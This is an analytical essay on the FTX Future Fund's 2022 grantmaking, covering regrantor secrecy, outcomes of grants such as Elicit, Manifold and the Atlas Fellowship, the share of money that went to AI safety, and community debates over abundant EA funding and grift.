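Jeff Kaufman guessed that regrantors on a public list would receive more requests than they could handle. He also thought a public list would defeat the purpose of regranting, because the fund wanted regrantors to use what they already knew about people around them, and a regrantor busy with requests would be working like an ordinary grantmaker. Gavin, another commenter, was more worried about how people would behave. He thought somebody could read everything a regrantor had written and design a project to match, and that every new acquaintance might be after money. He knew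 a former grantmaker who had left the job partly because of the flattery, and said he would probably refuse to be a public regrantor himself. Linch shared the worry but was not sure that money was worse in this respect than jobs, prestige or introductions, which people in EA also want from each other.

Ryan Carey added that a public list would leave the system open to a single regrantor funding something harmful. If each of 100 regrantors had a 1% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one, and their mistakes were independent, someone who knew three of them would have about a 3% chance of getting a yes. Someone who used the list to approach all 100 would have a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The real risk would be lower, since regrantors who think alike make the same mistakes and the fund's staff checked every grant, but a public list still makes it much easier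 to keep asking until somebody agrees.

Gavin also listed several drawbacks of secrecy. Regrantors may favour their friends, nobody outside can hold them to account, and people have a reason to spend their time socialising with anyone who might control a budget, particularly in the San Francisco Bay Area. He thought these risks were smaller than those of publicity, but pointed out that the open call had previously balanced the private programme.

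By July this was a problem, because the open call and the fund's other public forms had closed. A researcher with a good project but no connections had no obvious way to reach the money. Conventional foundations are often just as hard to approach, but the Future Fund had set out to find people those foundations miss. Such people could advertise in the September thread *What should Future Fund regrantors fund?*, where aogara looked for AI safety funding, but they could not know whether any regrantor was reading.

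Gavin suggested that a regrantor could post anonymously about what they were looking for and attach an application form. Strangers could then apply without knowing whom to flatter, and the regrantor could ignore as many applications as necessary. This compromise seems better than either publishing a full list of regrantors or saying nothing. It would not solve the problem of accountability, but the fund could have addressed that separately by publishing each regrantor's record under a number instead of a name. Readers could then have seen whether a regrantor's grants tended to go well or clustered around one institution.

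Other programmes have been more open. Clearer Thinking let applicants to its own regranting round publish their proposals. Manifund, a later programme that credits the Future Fund with pioneering regranting, publishes the regrantor's name and reasons with every grant so that the public can give feedback and hold regrantors accountable.

### Elicit and Manifold since 2022

Ought's Elicit is the most visible surviving project funded through the regranting programme. It uses language models to find academic papers and extract information from them. The regrantor justified the $5 million grant on AI safety grounds. Ought wanted to build AI systems whose work people can supervise step by step, which is easier to check than a finished answer with no explanation. Beckstead and colleagues described Elicit as contributing to research on that approach.

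In September 2023, Elicit left Ought and became a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a public purpose as well as profit. It raised $9 million and reported more than 200,000 monthly users. Ought kept a stake in the new company, according to Data Phoenix's *elicit becomes a public benefit corporation after raising 9m in seed funding*, so some of the value created with charitable money stayed with a charity. In February 2025, Elicit raised another $22 million at a $100 million valuation, and by then it had over 400,000 monthly users.

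The company is still active. In August 2026 it released features that let teams of researchers share projects (Mohanty and Annamalai, *AI-powered research is now multiplayer*, 2026). In October 2026 Elicit's home page, *AI for research & decision-making*, included the phrase "trusted by over 5 million researchers". This is the company's own figure, and it cannot be compared with the earlier figures because it does not refer to monthly use.

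The regrantor chose well by commercial standards, but it is much less clear that the grant achieved its purpose. A tool can help hundreds of thousands of people review medical literature without making advanced AI any easier to supervise. Evaluating the grant's effect on safety would require finding out whether other developers adopted Ought's methods or learned from them. Elicit's success with investors also makes its need for the grant harder to judge. The money may have kept the project going until venture capitalists could see its value, or they might have funded it a year earlier if no charity had.

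Manifold Markets received a $1 million investment for its prediction market, a site where users bet play money called mana on future events and the prices serve as estimates of how likely each event is. The regrantor offered $250,000 at first, on terms that capped the company's valuation at $10 million, and another $750,000 if Manifold raised the same amount from other investors. This was a sensible way for one person to make a large investment, because three-quarters of the money depended on others also deciding to back the company.

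Manifold later added sweepstakes, a form of betting with real prizes that worked around US restrictions on election and sports markets. In March 2025, it told its investors that it had shut the sweepstakes down and returned to play money, partly because those restrictions had loosened and competitors could now offer such markets directly. The site has survived the loss of an early backer and the failure of the sweepstakes plan. It also had an unforeseen effect. Manifold set up a charitable offshoot to receive a separate Future Fund grant for charity prediction markets, and that offshoot became Manifund.

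Nobody can judge from these two cases how good the other 166 grants were. Companies that survive are easy to follow because they issue announcements. There is no announcement when a student who received $5,000 goes into banking, or does excellent safety research that they would have done without the grant.

### The review due in October

Beckstead and colleagues planned to review the process and the quality of the grants more systematically starting in October. The fund does not appear to have published such a review before the team resigned a few weeks later.

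Even if the review had happened on time, it would have been hard to measure the grants' quality. The oldest grants from the wider programme were six months old, and in June the team was still designing a standard way to estimate cost-effectiveness. Any early judgement of quality, including the one that affected regrantors' pay, therefore probably relied heavily on the impressions of the staff who had approved the grants.

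An evaluator could have checked a few of the results cheaply a year later. One regrant provided up to $490,000 for the ML Safety Scholars Program, a nine-week summer course on machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students. That comes to $4,900 a place if the course was full. An evaluator could count how many students finished and how many were working in the field some years later. Another regrant provided up to $250,000 for AI Impacts, a research group, to repeat a 2016 survey that asked AI experts when machines would outperform people. An evaluator could check the survey's response rate and whether anyone used the results.

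The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which received $2 million to launch, would have been the easiest grantee to score. Its forecasters were to predict trends in charts from Our World in Data and explain their reasoning. If they are good, events they give a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. The open call had paid another organisation, Good Judgment, to forecast Our World in Data's trends. An evaluator could have compared the two on any questions they had in common and learned something about the grantees found through regranting and through the open call.

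Such checks would show whether a project did what it promised, but the fund also needed to know what would have happened without the money. Parker Whitfill suggested three ways to find out in a comment under the June report. One of them, comparing projects just above and just below a funding line, suits an open call better than regranting. Regrantors had no common scoring system, and the staff rejected few of their proposals, so hardly any projects would have fallen just below the line.

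His second idea relied on the fund having chosen some regrantors at random. Economists use a similar method to study courts that assign cases to judges at random. Strict and lenient judges get similar defendants, so later differences between the two groups of defendants must come from the judges. Whitfill thought the fund might learn in the same way which kinds of grantmaker make better grants, for instance whether those who prefer to give larger sums do better.

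Judges receive their cases at random, but regrantors found their own, so if the more generous regrantors had better results, they might have just known better people. An evaluator could use the fund's lottery to answer a narrower question, which is what happens when someone gets a budget instead of a recommendation form. The evaluator would compare everyone drawn as a regrantor with everyone drawn as a recommender, including those who never proposed anything. With perhaps 150 people, only some of them assigned by lottery, this could have shown whether budgets lead to more grants, but probably not whether they lead to more good, because one grant the size of Ought's would outweigh the rest.

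The fund considered having regrantors review the applications in a second open call. Assigning those applications at random would have made this a true version of the court experiment, because each regrantor would have received a similar mix and differences in the later results would have reflected their judgement.

Whitfill's third idea was to make approval itself partly random. This gives the cleanest answer and would suit the many small career grants. Suppose the fund had picked 30 of 60 borderline candidates by lot and checked three years later who was working on AI safety. If 70% of the funded group and 40% of the others were, the difference would be 30 percentage points with a standard error of about 12, large enough to take seriously. A difference of 15 points could easily be chance, and detecting it reliably would have required several hundred candidates, more than the whole programme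 had funded by June. Regrantors might also have disliked telling people they had personally encouraged to apply that they had been rejected at random.

All three designs require someone to track down both the people who got money and those who did not, and someone to pay for that work years after the grants. Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* is a more modest, informal account of its own successes and failures. The reviewer credits an early grant with helping a research team get started, but says the team would probably have found its later funding anyway. Another Manifund regrantor, in *some fun lessons i learned as a junior regrantor*, reports that asking his network for recommendations produced only one of his grants, and private knowledge only one more. The Future Fund's case for regranting rested on networks and local knowledge, and a few dozen frank accounts like these from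 its regrantors would have tested it at almost no cost.

An outsider could still do part of the work, because archived copies of the fund's grant lists survive, though they may be incomplete, and many recipients would be easy to find. But the lists do not include the proposals the staff turned down. Without those and the results of the draw, nobody outside the former team can make the comparisons Whitfill had in mind.

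## Grants chosen by staff, and where the money went

The Future Fund had awarded $132 million by the end of June 2022. Its own staff awarded $73 million of that through 25 grants, an average of $2.9 million each. This was more than twice what regrantors awarded through 168 mostly small grants. Sixteen of the staff-led grants were for $500,000 or more, and they totaled $71 million, over half of everything the fund had awarded. A handful of people chose these grants because they had heard of the projects and thought they were good.

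Beckstead and colleagues did not claim that staff-led grantmaking was new. They had expected it to turn up some easy opportunities and give a good return on their time, but not to grow very large. They also expected that other funders would pay for most of the best grants anyway. By June, their experience had matched these expectations, which did not surprise them because Beckstead had done the same kind of work at Open Philanthropy. They planned to continue staff-led grants "in the background" and focus mostly on the experiments.

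They did not explain why the channel could not grow, but staff still had to find and judge every project, and few organisations in these fields could have used a much larger grant well.

The team's expectation about other funders matters more for judging what the $73 million achieved. Suppose Open Philanthropy would have given a conference organiser $10 million, but the Future Fund did so first. The conferences happen either way, and the effect of the grant is to leave Open Philanthropy with $10 million for its next-best idea. If Open Philanthropy already had more money than good ideas, as one reader had suggested at the launch, that $10 million would be worth much less than its face value. The staff-led grants most likely to have changed anything were the ones other funders would have refused, and by the team's own account those were mostly not the best ones.

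### The portfolio by size and area

The average grant across all channels was about $500,000, but few grants were near that size. Forty-one of the 262 grants accounted for $109 million, or 83% of the money, while the 119 grants under $50,000 totaled about $2 million. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars. Beckstead and colleagues rounded them, so the channel amounts do not always add up to the total.

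| | Grants | Total | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By area** | | | | | |
| Effective altruism | 61 | 34 | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | 30 | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | 20 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Other | 17 | 16 | under 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Epistemic institutions | 21 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
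| Economic growth | 9 | 7 | 5 | under 1 | 2 |
| Values and reflective processes | 13 | 3 | 1 | under 1 | 2 |
| Great power relations | 6 | 2 | under 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Research that can help the fund improve | 4 | 1 | under 1 | under 1 | 1 |
| Space governance | 7 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | 0 |
| **By size** | | | | | |
| $500,000 or more | 41 | 109 | 23 | 15 | 71 |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 102 | 20 | 7 | 12 | 2 |
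| Under $50,000 | 119 | 2 | 2 | under 1 | under 1 |
| **All** | 262 | 132 | 31 | 27 | 73 |

A few large grants determine most of these totals. A single staff-led grant of $15 million makes up nearly all of "Other". It is almost certainly the grant to Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, since the amounts match. One investment in a vaccine company accounts for a third of the money for biological risk. "Epistemic institutions", the fund's name for forecasting and other ways of helping people reach accurate beliefs, received 21 grants but about half as much money as "Other".

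### How much went to AI

AI received more grants than any other area, 76 of the 262, but only $20 million, or about 15% of the money. Effective altruism itself received $34 million, and biological risk $30 million. The average AI grant was about $260,000, compared with $1 million for biological risk.

AI's share also varied between the channels, at about 35% in regranting, 19% in the open call and 7% among the staff-led grants. The 7% was a single grant of $5 million, which Beckstead and colleagues did not name among their examples. A second grant of the same size would have roughly doubled the share, so the low figure is weak evidence that the staff cared less about AI than their regrantors did. The staff may also have thought that Open Philanthropy was already supporting the larger AI safety organisations, or there may have been few organisations that could use several million dollars.

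Citing the Future Fund as a case of $132 million going quickly to AI safety therefore overstates the amount by a factor of more than six. About three-quarters of the AI money went through the two experimental channels, compared with 44% of the fund's money overall. If the fund counted Elicit under AI, three recipients (Elicit, the unnamed staff-led grant and Lionel Levine's alignment research) received a total of $11.5 million, and the other 73 AI grants shared about $8.5 million.

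This makes 2022 a fairly good precedent for quickly giving modest sums to many researchers and students, but a poor one for a funder with hundreds of millions of dollars for AI safety, because none of the fund's AI grants was much larger than $5 million. All of its grants of $10 million or more went to other fields.

The strict total leaves out some money that probably helped AI safety indirectly. Grants under effective altruism paid for conferences, student groups, office space and LessWrong, a forum where people discuss a lot of alignment research. Some of the people who used them already worked on AI or later did. But counting the whole $34 million as AI safety funding would greatly overstate the amount, since the conferences and student groups also served people interested in malaria or farm animals.

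A later and higher estimate puts the fund's AI safety giving at about $32 million between February and 1 August 2022. It comes from the fund's own public grants database, so it is not independent evidence of what grantees received. It leaves out later grants because the bankruptcy put many of them in doubt, but it may still be too high if some of the listed grants never reached the recipients. The extra $12 million could be new grants made in July, or it could partly reflect a broader definition of AI safety. Even at $32 million, AI safety would be only about 20% of the $160 million that Kahn reported for September.

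Either figure was a lot of money for AI safety at the time. The same kind of count of Open Philanthropy's database gives about $46 million for AI safety in 2023, when Open Philanthropy was probably the field's largest funder. At the pace implied by the $32 million estimate, the Future Fund would have given more than that in a year. The Future Fund therefore briefly provided a very large part of AI safety funding, even though AI safety was a fairly small part of its grantmaking.

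### Longview, the Centre for Effective Altruism, HelixNano and Lightcone

Beckstead and colleagues listed five of their largest staff-led awards, which totaled about $46 million. The Atlas Fellowship for school students has the best-documented history of the five. The other four received about $41 million, nearly a third of everything the fund had awarded.

| Recipient | Award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
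| Longview Philanthropy | $15 million | Its own grantmaking, including on nuclear weapons policy and global priorities research |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | about $14 million | General support for conferences, student groups and online resources |
| HelixNano | $10 million | Investment in early trials of a Covid-19 vaccine meant to work against all variants |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $2 million | LessWrong, conferences and events, and an office for EA organisations |

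The team considered the Longview grant probably the most distinctive of the 25, because it was another experiment with regranting, but with the budget going to an organisation with its own grantmaking staff instead of to an individual. Longview had the advantage of being able to investigate proposals properly and be held to account under its own name, while individual regrantors worked part-time and in private.

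But the $15 million grant to Longview also makes the fund look faster than it was. The June total counts the money as awarded, although Longview, itself a grantmaker, still had to find people to give it to. Evaluating the grant means looking at the projects Longview chose and whether its other donors would have paid for them. The second part is hard to tell from outside because an organisation's money all goes into the same budget. The staff also worked with Longview's media arm on a $900,000 blog prize for writing about effective altruism and longtermism.

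The grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism is the clearest example of the conventional route. MacAskill had helped found the organisation about a decade earlier, and it ran much of the movement's shared infrastructure, including the EA Forum, where people debated the fund's work. The forum and the conferences existed before the Future Fund and outlasted it, so their survival is weak evidence of the grant's effect. A better test would be what the organisation did in 2022 that it would otherwise have cut or postponed, but this is difficult to trace because general support is deliberately not tied to particular projects.

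HelixNano's $10 million had a much more definite purpose, which was to pay for laboratory work and a Phase 1 trial. It was an investment, so the fund could have made money if the company succeeded. A Phase 1 trial gives a vaccine to a small number of volunteers, mainly to check that it is safe. Even after an excellent result, the vaccine would have needed larger and far more expensive trials to establish whether it prevented disease, so the investment could have fully achieved its purpose without producing a vaccine anyone could buy.

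Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, described some of its later history in an online discussion about the Atlas Fellowship. Lightcone was renovating a Berkeley hotel that became Lighthaven, a conference venue. Its contractors kept stopping to ask about small expenses, and Habryka thought the savings didn't justify the interruptions to his team. He told some of the contractors to treat the budget as unlimited and to check with him only about unexpected purchases above $15,000. The work went somewhat over budget, but he thought the approach had been worth it overall. He also said Lightcone had kept more detailed accounts since FTX collapsed.

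Habryka did not say that the Future Fund's $2 million paid for any of this, and the hotel was not among the grant's stated purposes. The reasoning still illustrates how abundant money changes an organisation's decisions. Staff time can be worth more than the price of some building materials, but how freely a manager can spend money to save time depends on whether a funder will cover the overrun. After November 2022, Lightcone had much less reason to assume that one would.

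### The Atlas Fellowship

Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and a third co-founder announced the Atlas Fellowship on 3 April 2022. It offered about 100 students aged 14 to 19, from anywhere in the world, a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme in the San Francisco Bay Area (*High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, 2022). The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy each provided $5 million, according to the EA Forum's entry on the programme.

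In June, Beckstead and colleagues at the Future Fund called it a clear example of the massively scalable projects they had hoped to get from the open call. Vollmer later wrote that he had hoped to expand it to hundreds of students a year.

The founders argued that many of the world's problems lack talented people to work on them, and that many such people are still in high school, spending their free time on activities meant to impress colleges like Harvard. They thought money and interesting peers would let these students learn or build something useful instead. Open Philanthropy counted its own $5 million as part of its work to enlarge the community of people reducing global catastrophic risks. The scholarships were therefore partly a way to recruit future researchers, years before most of them would choose a career.

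Atlas also paid $500 to anyone who nominated a student it later accepted. One commenter worried that this would encourage glowing references for weak candidates. An organiser replied that nominations only spread the word and played no part in admissions. Applicants completed written stages and interviews, with puzzles and odd questions such as whether aliens would prefer the taste of human food or the sound of human music. The Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023) reports that Atlas ran five 11-day programmes in 2022 for 111 fellows from 18 countries.

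#### Did the students need $50,000?

After Open Philanthropy made another grant to Atlas in December 2022, a rejected applicant who was friends with many of the fellows published *Atlas Fellowship why do 100 high schoolers need $50k each*. The writer added up the prizes:

- $5 million for 100 scholarships of $50,000
- $240,000 for 20 smaller scholarships in India
- $500,000 for 500 finalists, who got $1,000 each
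- $1 million for a fund to support students' projects

That comes to $6.74 million, not counting teachers, travel and accommodation. The writer estimated the full cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow. This is plausible, since the original $10 million would come to about $90,000 for each of the 111 fellows if Atlas spent all of it on the first year.

The writer's best question was why the scholarship had to be so large. Two older summer camps, SPARC and ESPR, had attracted talented teenagers for almost a decade without paying them nearly as much. If $25,000 would have drawn 80% or 90% of the same applicants, half the scholarship money bought very little. The writer suspected that even $5,000 with no conditions would have worked as well.

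The writer had also heard that many fellows' parents could already pay for university. A fellow replied with the results of a poll that Vollmer had run. Seven respondents said their parents were paying for everything, nine already had a full scholarship, and 36 said a full scholarship would help their career or reduce their loans. So 16 of 52, or about 31%, had their costs covered. The same fellow had also talked to friends in the programme and counted five who could easily afford college and 12 who could not, a similar proportion.

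This is weak evidence because students had a reason to say that more money would help, as another commenter pointed out, and because only about half the fellows answered. But it suggests that most of the money went to people who had some use for it, contrary to the harshest version of the complaint.

It is unclear whether Atlas found students whom nobody else would have found. The Perse School, a fee-paying school in Cambridge, England, reported in *Perse students chosen for groundbreaking US education project* that Atlas had selected four of its pupils. Those four made up nearly 4% of the fellows. They may all have been excellent choices, but pupils at such a school usually have plenty of people looking out for them. A programme that recruits through olympiads and word of mouth will tend to find students like these.

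#### What the money was supposed to buy

Several commenters thought it didn't matter whether recipients needed the money for tuition. One, who had no connection to Atlas, recalled having to sell corporate software and teach maths to pay for early research, and thought $50,000 would have given them much more freedom. A fellow whose family could afford college said the scholarship let them consider working unpaid for a company abroad for a year, which even rich parents might not pay for.

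This is a reasonable case for giving ambitious young people money, but it fits Atlas's rules awkwardly because the scholarship was for educational expenses. One commenter asked why a programme meant to give students freedom would limit what they could buy. Another pointed out that the Long-Term Future Fund already paid living costs during early research, provided people had a particular project in mind. A 17-year-old often has no such project yet, so Atlas might have reached people earlier, but it had less information for choosing them.

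A fellow who later worked for Atlas as a junior counsellor defended the program on AI safety grounds. The fellow guessed that about 60 of the students were heading for computer science, mathematics or something similar. Fewer than 500 people worked full time on AI alignment at the time, so the fellow argued that even a few more researchers would be a noticeable addition. The application also included an essay on AI risk, and the fellow thought a $50,000 prize made it easier to get the attention of thousands of clever teenagers, including those who did not win.

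If six of the 60 Atlas students eventually worked on AI safety because of the program, which seems optimistic, the $10 million would have come to about $1.7 million for each of them. The regrantors' grants to Andi Peng and Thomas Kwa each cost less than one Atlas scholarship and paid for alignment research they could do immediately. Atlas could still have been the better investment, but only with a result like one of its students becoming an exceptional researcher.

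The rejected applicant's post also contained rumours, some of which did not hold up well. One was that Atlas had spent $10,000 on a coffee table. Habryka replied that Lightcone had bought the table from Atlas at its listing price because Vollmer found it excessive, and another commenter put that price at $2,200. A member of the Atlas team declined to answer the post because the applicant had leaked documents and accused a student, apparently wrongly, of taking two scholarships. This was understandable, but it left the question about the size of the scholarship without a proper public answer there.

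#### A smaller second year, and the end

Atlas is one of the few cases where we can see what another funder did after the Future Fund was gone. Open Philanthropy added $1.8 million for general support in December 2022, and Longterm Wiki's *Atlas Fellowship — General Support (2023)* records another $2 million in April 2023. This partly supports the staff's expectation that others would pay for such grants. The programme continued, but Atlas announced in a second post, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, that the scholarship had fallen from $50,000 to $10,000. With up to 100 places, that cut the total cost of scholarships from about $5 million to $1 million.

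Saving money may not have been the only reason for the cut, because the founders had by then heard plenty of criticism of the $50,000. The change provided a rough test of the rejected applicant's theory. If as many students applied for $10,000 as had applied for $50,000, and they were as able, most of the first year's scholarship money was unnecessary. Atlas had both sets of applications and could have compared them, although a new programme usually becomes better known in its second year, which would have made the smaller scholarship look more effective than it was.

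In November 2023, 19 months after the launch, Vollmer announced that Atlas would run no more programmes. He wrote that funders were now unlikely to support expanding to hundreds of students a year. He also wrote that Atlas had helped exceptional students take on ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". He and other staff had decided that they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

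The disappointing results are the most informative of these reasons, because founders rarely admit to them. If money had been the only problem, Atlas could have stayed small, as SPARC and ESPR had. Vollmer mentioned a thorough evaluation in the letter but gave no figures. The Atlas website had testimonials instead. One was from a Singaporean fellow who had helped to write a proposal for an international AI verification agency, part of a report for the United Nations disaster risk office. Other fellows called the programme life-changing. They were probably sincere, but the website would not have quoted fellows who were bored.

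The fellow who had worked as a counsellor thought it would take five to ten years to know whether Atlas had succeeded, so the first fair assessment would come in about 2028, when most of the 2022 fellows will have finished university. Atlas also has an unusually good comparison group, because it planned to name 500 finalists in its first year and give each of them $1,000 and five books. The fellows were presumably stronger candidates on average, so an evaluator would have to focus on the finalists who came closest to getting a place. If those finalists end up doing much the same things as the fellows, the fellows' extra $49,000 made little difference.

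## How applicants and the community reacted to the money

The Atlas scholarships became controversial within three days of their announcement. By 6 April 2022, a user called CitizenTen had written on the EA Forum that a prize larger than most adults earn in a year would make people abandon their hesitations about cheating. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* later listed the post as one of seven popular ones from that spring about money in EA.

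The open call had closed on 21 March and regranting was just widening, so the writers were reacting to announcements, invitations and rumours, and could not know how any of the grants would turn out. Many of their examples, such as free dinners and retreats for students, had no particular connection with the Future Fund. *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (Rosenfeld, 2022) traced the change to pledges by three donors, Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Bankman-Fried. The debate is therefore better evidence about abundant money than about fast grantmaking.

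The first and mildest of the seven posts was Nathan Young's *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* (2022). Young had lived on about $12,000 a year after university and found it surreal that he could now consider applying for five times as much. He did not think most of his anxiety was rational. He had seen little evidence that the Future Fund had lowered its standards for its main grants, though he suspected that a typical member of EA could get $10,000 more easily than a year earlier. The fund's later figures are consistent with both impressions, since it rejected 96% of open-call applicants while regrantors made 110 grants of under $50,000. Young also disliked a popular joke that anyone with a whim, such as learning to rollerblade, should apply to the Future Fund for it.

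MacAskill (2022) answered the critics on 10 May in *EA and the current funding situation*. He was on the Future Fund's team but wrote in a personal capacity. He shared several of the critics' worries but thought EA was more likely to fail by doing too little. Rosenfeld's post ended up with a score of 568 on the forum and MacAskill's with 569, so many readers probably agreed with both.

Critics worried about at least four problems. People might pretend to share EA's aims, sincere people might drift towards whatever paid, grantees might stop criticising their funders, and generous spending might change who joined and who left.

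### Pretending to care

CitizenTen claimed that people were boasting on the internet about EA grants, with remarks like "all I had to do was pretend to care about x", and had heard of online chat groups devoted to gaming the application process. CitizenTen argued that more such people would apply as the rewards grew, and that some would get through however good the interviews were. CitizenTen still opposed stricter funding, because it would make EA as timid as other institutions, and loyalty tests, because they would drive out people who disagreed with the majority.

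A commenter asked how common the problem was and what evidence there was for it. CitizenTen replied that the evidence was hearsay, anecdotes and conversations. The post had said that the problem had "yet to become an actual problem" and that sincere people still far outnumbered the rest.

In May, Ben Kuhn gave a more worrying account of how grift might grow. He thought that without countermeasures, a movement would end up closer to 100% grift than 50%. Losing half the money to grifters would only halve EA's effectiveness, he wrote, which is tolerable when the best projects are many times better than the average one. In his model, which he took from *Moral Mazes*, a book about corporate managers, grifters tend to get ahead because they spend all their effort on getting money and power, while honest people spend much of theirs on the work. Grifters also block information that would reveal what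 they are doing, and they prefer colleagues who will not expose them. Honest people find such places unpleasant and leave.

One commenter objected that EA funders gave money quickly but not carelessly. A newcomer might get a first grant by saying the right things, the commenter argued, but would have to show results to get a second. Another commenter asked which AI safety organisations had found it harder to raise money because of poor results, and was given one name and told of others that were not public.

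Funders' ability to see results matters more here than anyone's motives. In the same discussion, a commenter pointed out that a customer does not need a pizza seller to care about his diet, because the customer can check the toppings. A funder can similarly check whether a conference took place. It is far harder to tell whether a year of AI alignment theory brought anyone closer to a safe system, so someone who only pretended to care could last longer in that field.

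Kuhn's evidence was thin. He had heard several people repeat remarks like the ones CitizenTen described. He also knew someone with substantial funding who admitted that the case for their project was tenuous by the donors' values. But Kuhn thought the project would do a lot of good if it succeeded, so it is hardly an example of grift.

Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, made a similar prediction in a memo he posted under MacAskill's essay. He thought that within five years, many of EA's leaders might each have somebody working full-time on how to get money, power or status from them. He based this partly on asking academics in competitive fields how much of their lunchtime conversation was about impressing grant and tenure committees. Their answers ranged from 25% to 75%, with a median of about half.

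If that is roughly right, the pressure on applicants long predates FTX and can exist without abundant money. Academics study their funders closely because grants are scarce. A commenter under Kuhn's post suggested that scarcity could make the pressure worse. A technology company that hires only the best performers in its interviews may mostly get people who looked up the questions beforehand, whereas if it hires any solid candidate, some will value their integrity enough not to do so.

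The Future Fund's records do not show how common pretence was. The large majority of open-call applications had little to do with its aims. This shows that many strangers wanted money, but it suggests that most of them made little effort to pretend. Anyone who pretended well would look like a sincere applicant in the figures. Habryka's five-year period also runs until 2027, and the fund lasted only six months after he posted the memo.

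### Sincere people following the money

Rosenfeld was more concerned about people who meant well. He imagined a first-year student who reads a free copy of *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to EA, and asks how to get involved. The student learns that anyone who starts a longtermist group will be paid for their time and flown to conferences around the world, a better offer than any other student society makes. Rosenfeld doubted that this student would spend long looking for flaws in longtermism, or would walk away if they weren't quite sure about it. He had spoken to several organisers who were unconvinced by longtermism but "default to following the money".

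Nobody in this example has to lie. Rosenfeld cited psychological research in which financial incentives altered people's moral judgements, and other work in which people judged evidence against their existing views more strictly than evidence for them. He thought longtermism was especially vulnerable because it was the best-funded part of EA and the part where people take longest to find out whether they were right.

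A commenter called freedomandutility was choosing between three internships and a summer of online courses and start-up work. One of the internships paid £11,000 more than any other option. They wanted to decide on impact alone but found it difficult. Another commenter, Larks, replied that they *should* let the money influence them, because a higher salary is evidence that donors think the work matters more. A third, weeatquince, said this depends on how much one trusts a few large grantmakers.

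That last point seems right, because a price in an ordinary market reflects the judgements of many buyers, while in EA a handful of people could set it. Salaries also differed for reasons that had little to do with impact, so a graduate comparing them would mostly learn what each employer could afford. One commenter on Young's post noted that Animal Charity Evaluators had only just raised its director's pay to about $94,000, while Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, advertised several mid-level jobs at $100,000 to $170,000. Others attributed the gap to competition with technology companies and to how easily each field could raise money.

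A commenter on *Some half baked worries about ‘EA has loads of money now’* compared living on grants to living in a rich planned economy. People who get the money they ask for may keep wondering whether others think they are squandering it, and people who are refused may feel that the decision was arbitrary.

There is better evidence for this kind of drift than for outright pretence. Some people described their own temptations, and the Future Fund's staff found many applications "shoehorned" into its areas of interest. It is less clear how much harm the drift did. Funders publish their priorities to change what people work on, and a biologist who takes up pandemic prevention because there is money for it may be doing what the funder hoped for. The drift is harmful when the applicant knows something the funder does not, or when only the label on the project changes.

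### Keeping quiet about a funder

Rosenfeld noted that people with EA funding might find it harder to publish a post like his. They benefit from the status quo, others may call them hypocrites, and criticism can feel like a betrayal of their funders. As more people in EA took the money, fewer would be free of these pressures. He wanted funders to make clear that grants, including small ones for travel, did not depend on agreeing with the funders' views.

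MacAskill agreed that funding could distort people's beliefs, though he suspected that deference to people with a reputation for brilliance was a bigger problem. He pointed out that three to five of the ten most popular EA Forum posts were critical or self-critical. He also said the Future Fund had set up regranting partly to spread decisions among more people, so that someone with an unpopular idea could approach several people with different views.

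Neither point is very reassuring. A list of popular posts doesn't show how many others people decided not to write. The regrantors may have had different opinions, but they all drew on the same donor's money, and the fund's staff could veto their grants. Having a hundred regrantors to choose from would not have helped a researcher who wanted to criticise Bankman-Fried himself.

A later comment supports Rosenfeld. Under *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, somebody who had talked to Bankman-Fried wrote that even after the crash they did not want to insult him, in case he regained his influence. This sometimes made them too cautious, and sometimes they overcompensated and became reckless. The same commenter thought that MacAskill's essay should also have asked whether the money was ethically obtained. People may have failed to ask because they trusted Bankman-Fried, not because they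 feared him, and it would be hard to determine which reason applied from a survey taken years later.

Friendship could have a similar effect. Under Rosenfeld's post, andrew_richardson worried that some grantmakers socialised with the people they funded, while another commenter, Emrik, thought this could improve decisions. The argument over regrantors' conflicts of interest was similar. Even if Emrik is right about choosing grantees, it is awkward to tell a friend publicly that their fund is wasting money, especially when that friend pays your salary.

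### Who joined and who left

By April 2022, Rosenfeld was answering more objections about EA's spending than about its ideas. People asked why EA had paid for his transatlantic flights to a conference, or why sending privileged students away for a weekend was the best use of charitable money. He thought most of this spending was probably worthwhile. But some of the complaints came from committed members, and he feared that good people would leave or never join.

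One commenter, freedomandutility, had been at an EA party where hundreds of pounds' worth of food mostly went to waste, and thought they would have been much less likely to stay in EA if this had happened earlier on. Another, Chris Shaw, remembered a party that sounded identical, where somebody told him that this kind of spending alienated young people from less privileged backgrounds. But Jan-Willem van Putten knew many people from poorer families who had avoided EA careers because the pay was too low and insecure. Generous salaries could help these people join, even if wasted food put some of them off.

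Other people had found the old frugality off-putting. The commenter evhub said that when he first got involved, EA's reluctance to pay for things like retreats and dinners made him doubt that its members took their own cost-benefit calculations seriously. Ryan Carey added that years of frugality had selected for frugal people, so people inside EA would underestimate how many outsiders felt differently. Ben West reported that when he was hiring, more candidates asked why the salary wasn't far above the market rate than asked why an altruistic organisation paid so much. Another commenter, writing under Young's post, reported a Twitter poll in which 71% of respondents from EA, and 59% of a small group of others, thought EA charities should be more like for-profit companies, but warned that the sample was not representative.

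Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explained that when frugality disappeared, so did a signal of altruism that was hard to fake. MacAskill similarly wrote in his essay that he takes somebody's moral claims seriously if they live on rice and beans and give away part of their income. Somebody in business class may be just as committed, but a stranger cannot tell. Todd wanted new signals, such as giving away 10% of one's income or taking on ambitious projects that might well fail. Only the first requires a personal sacrifice, as frugality did, because a funder can pay somebody to attempt an ambitious project.

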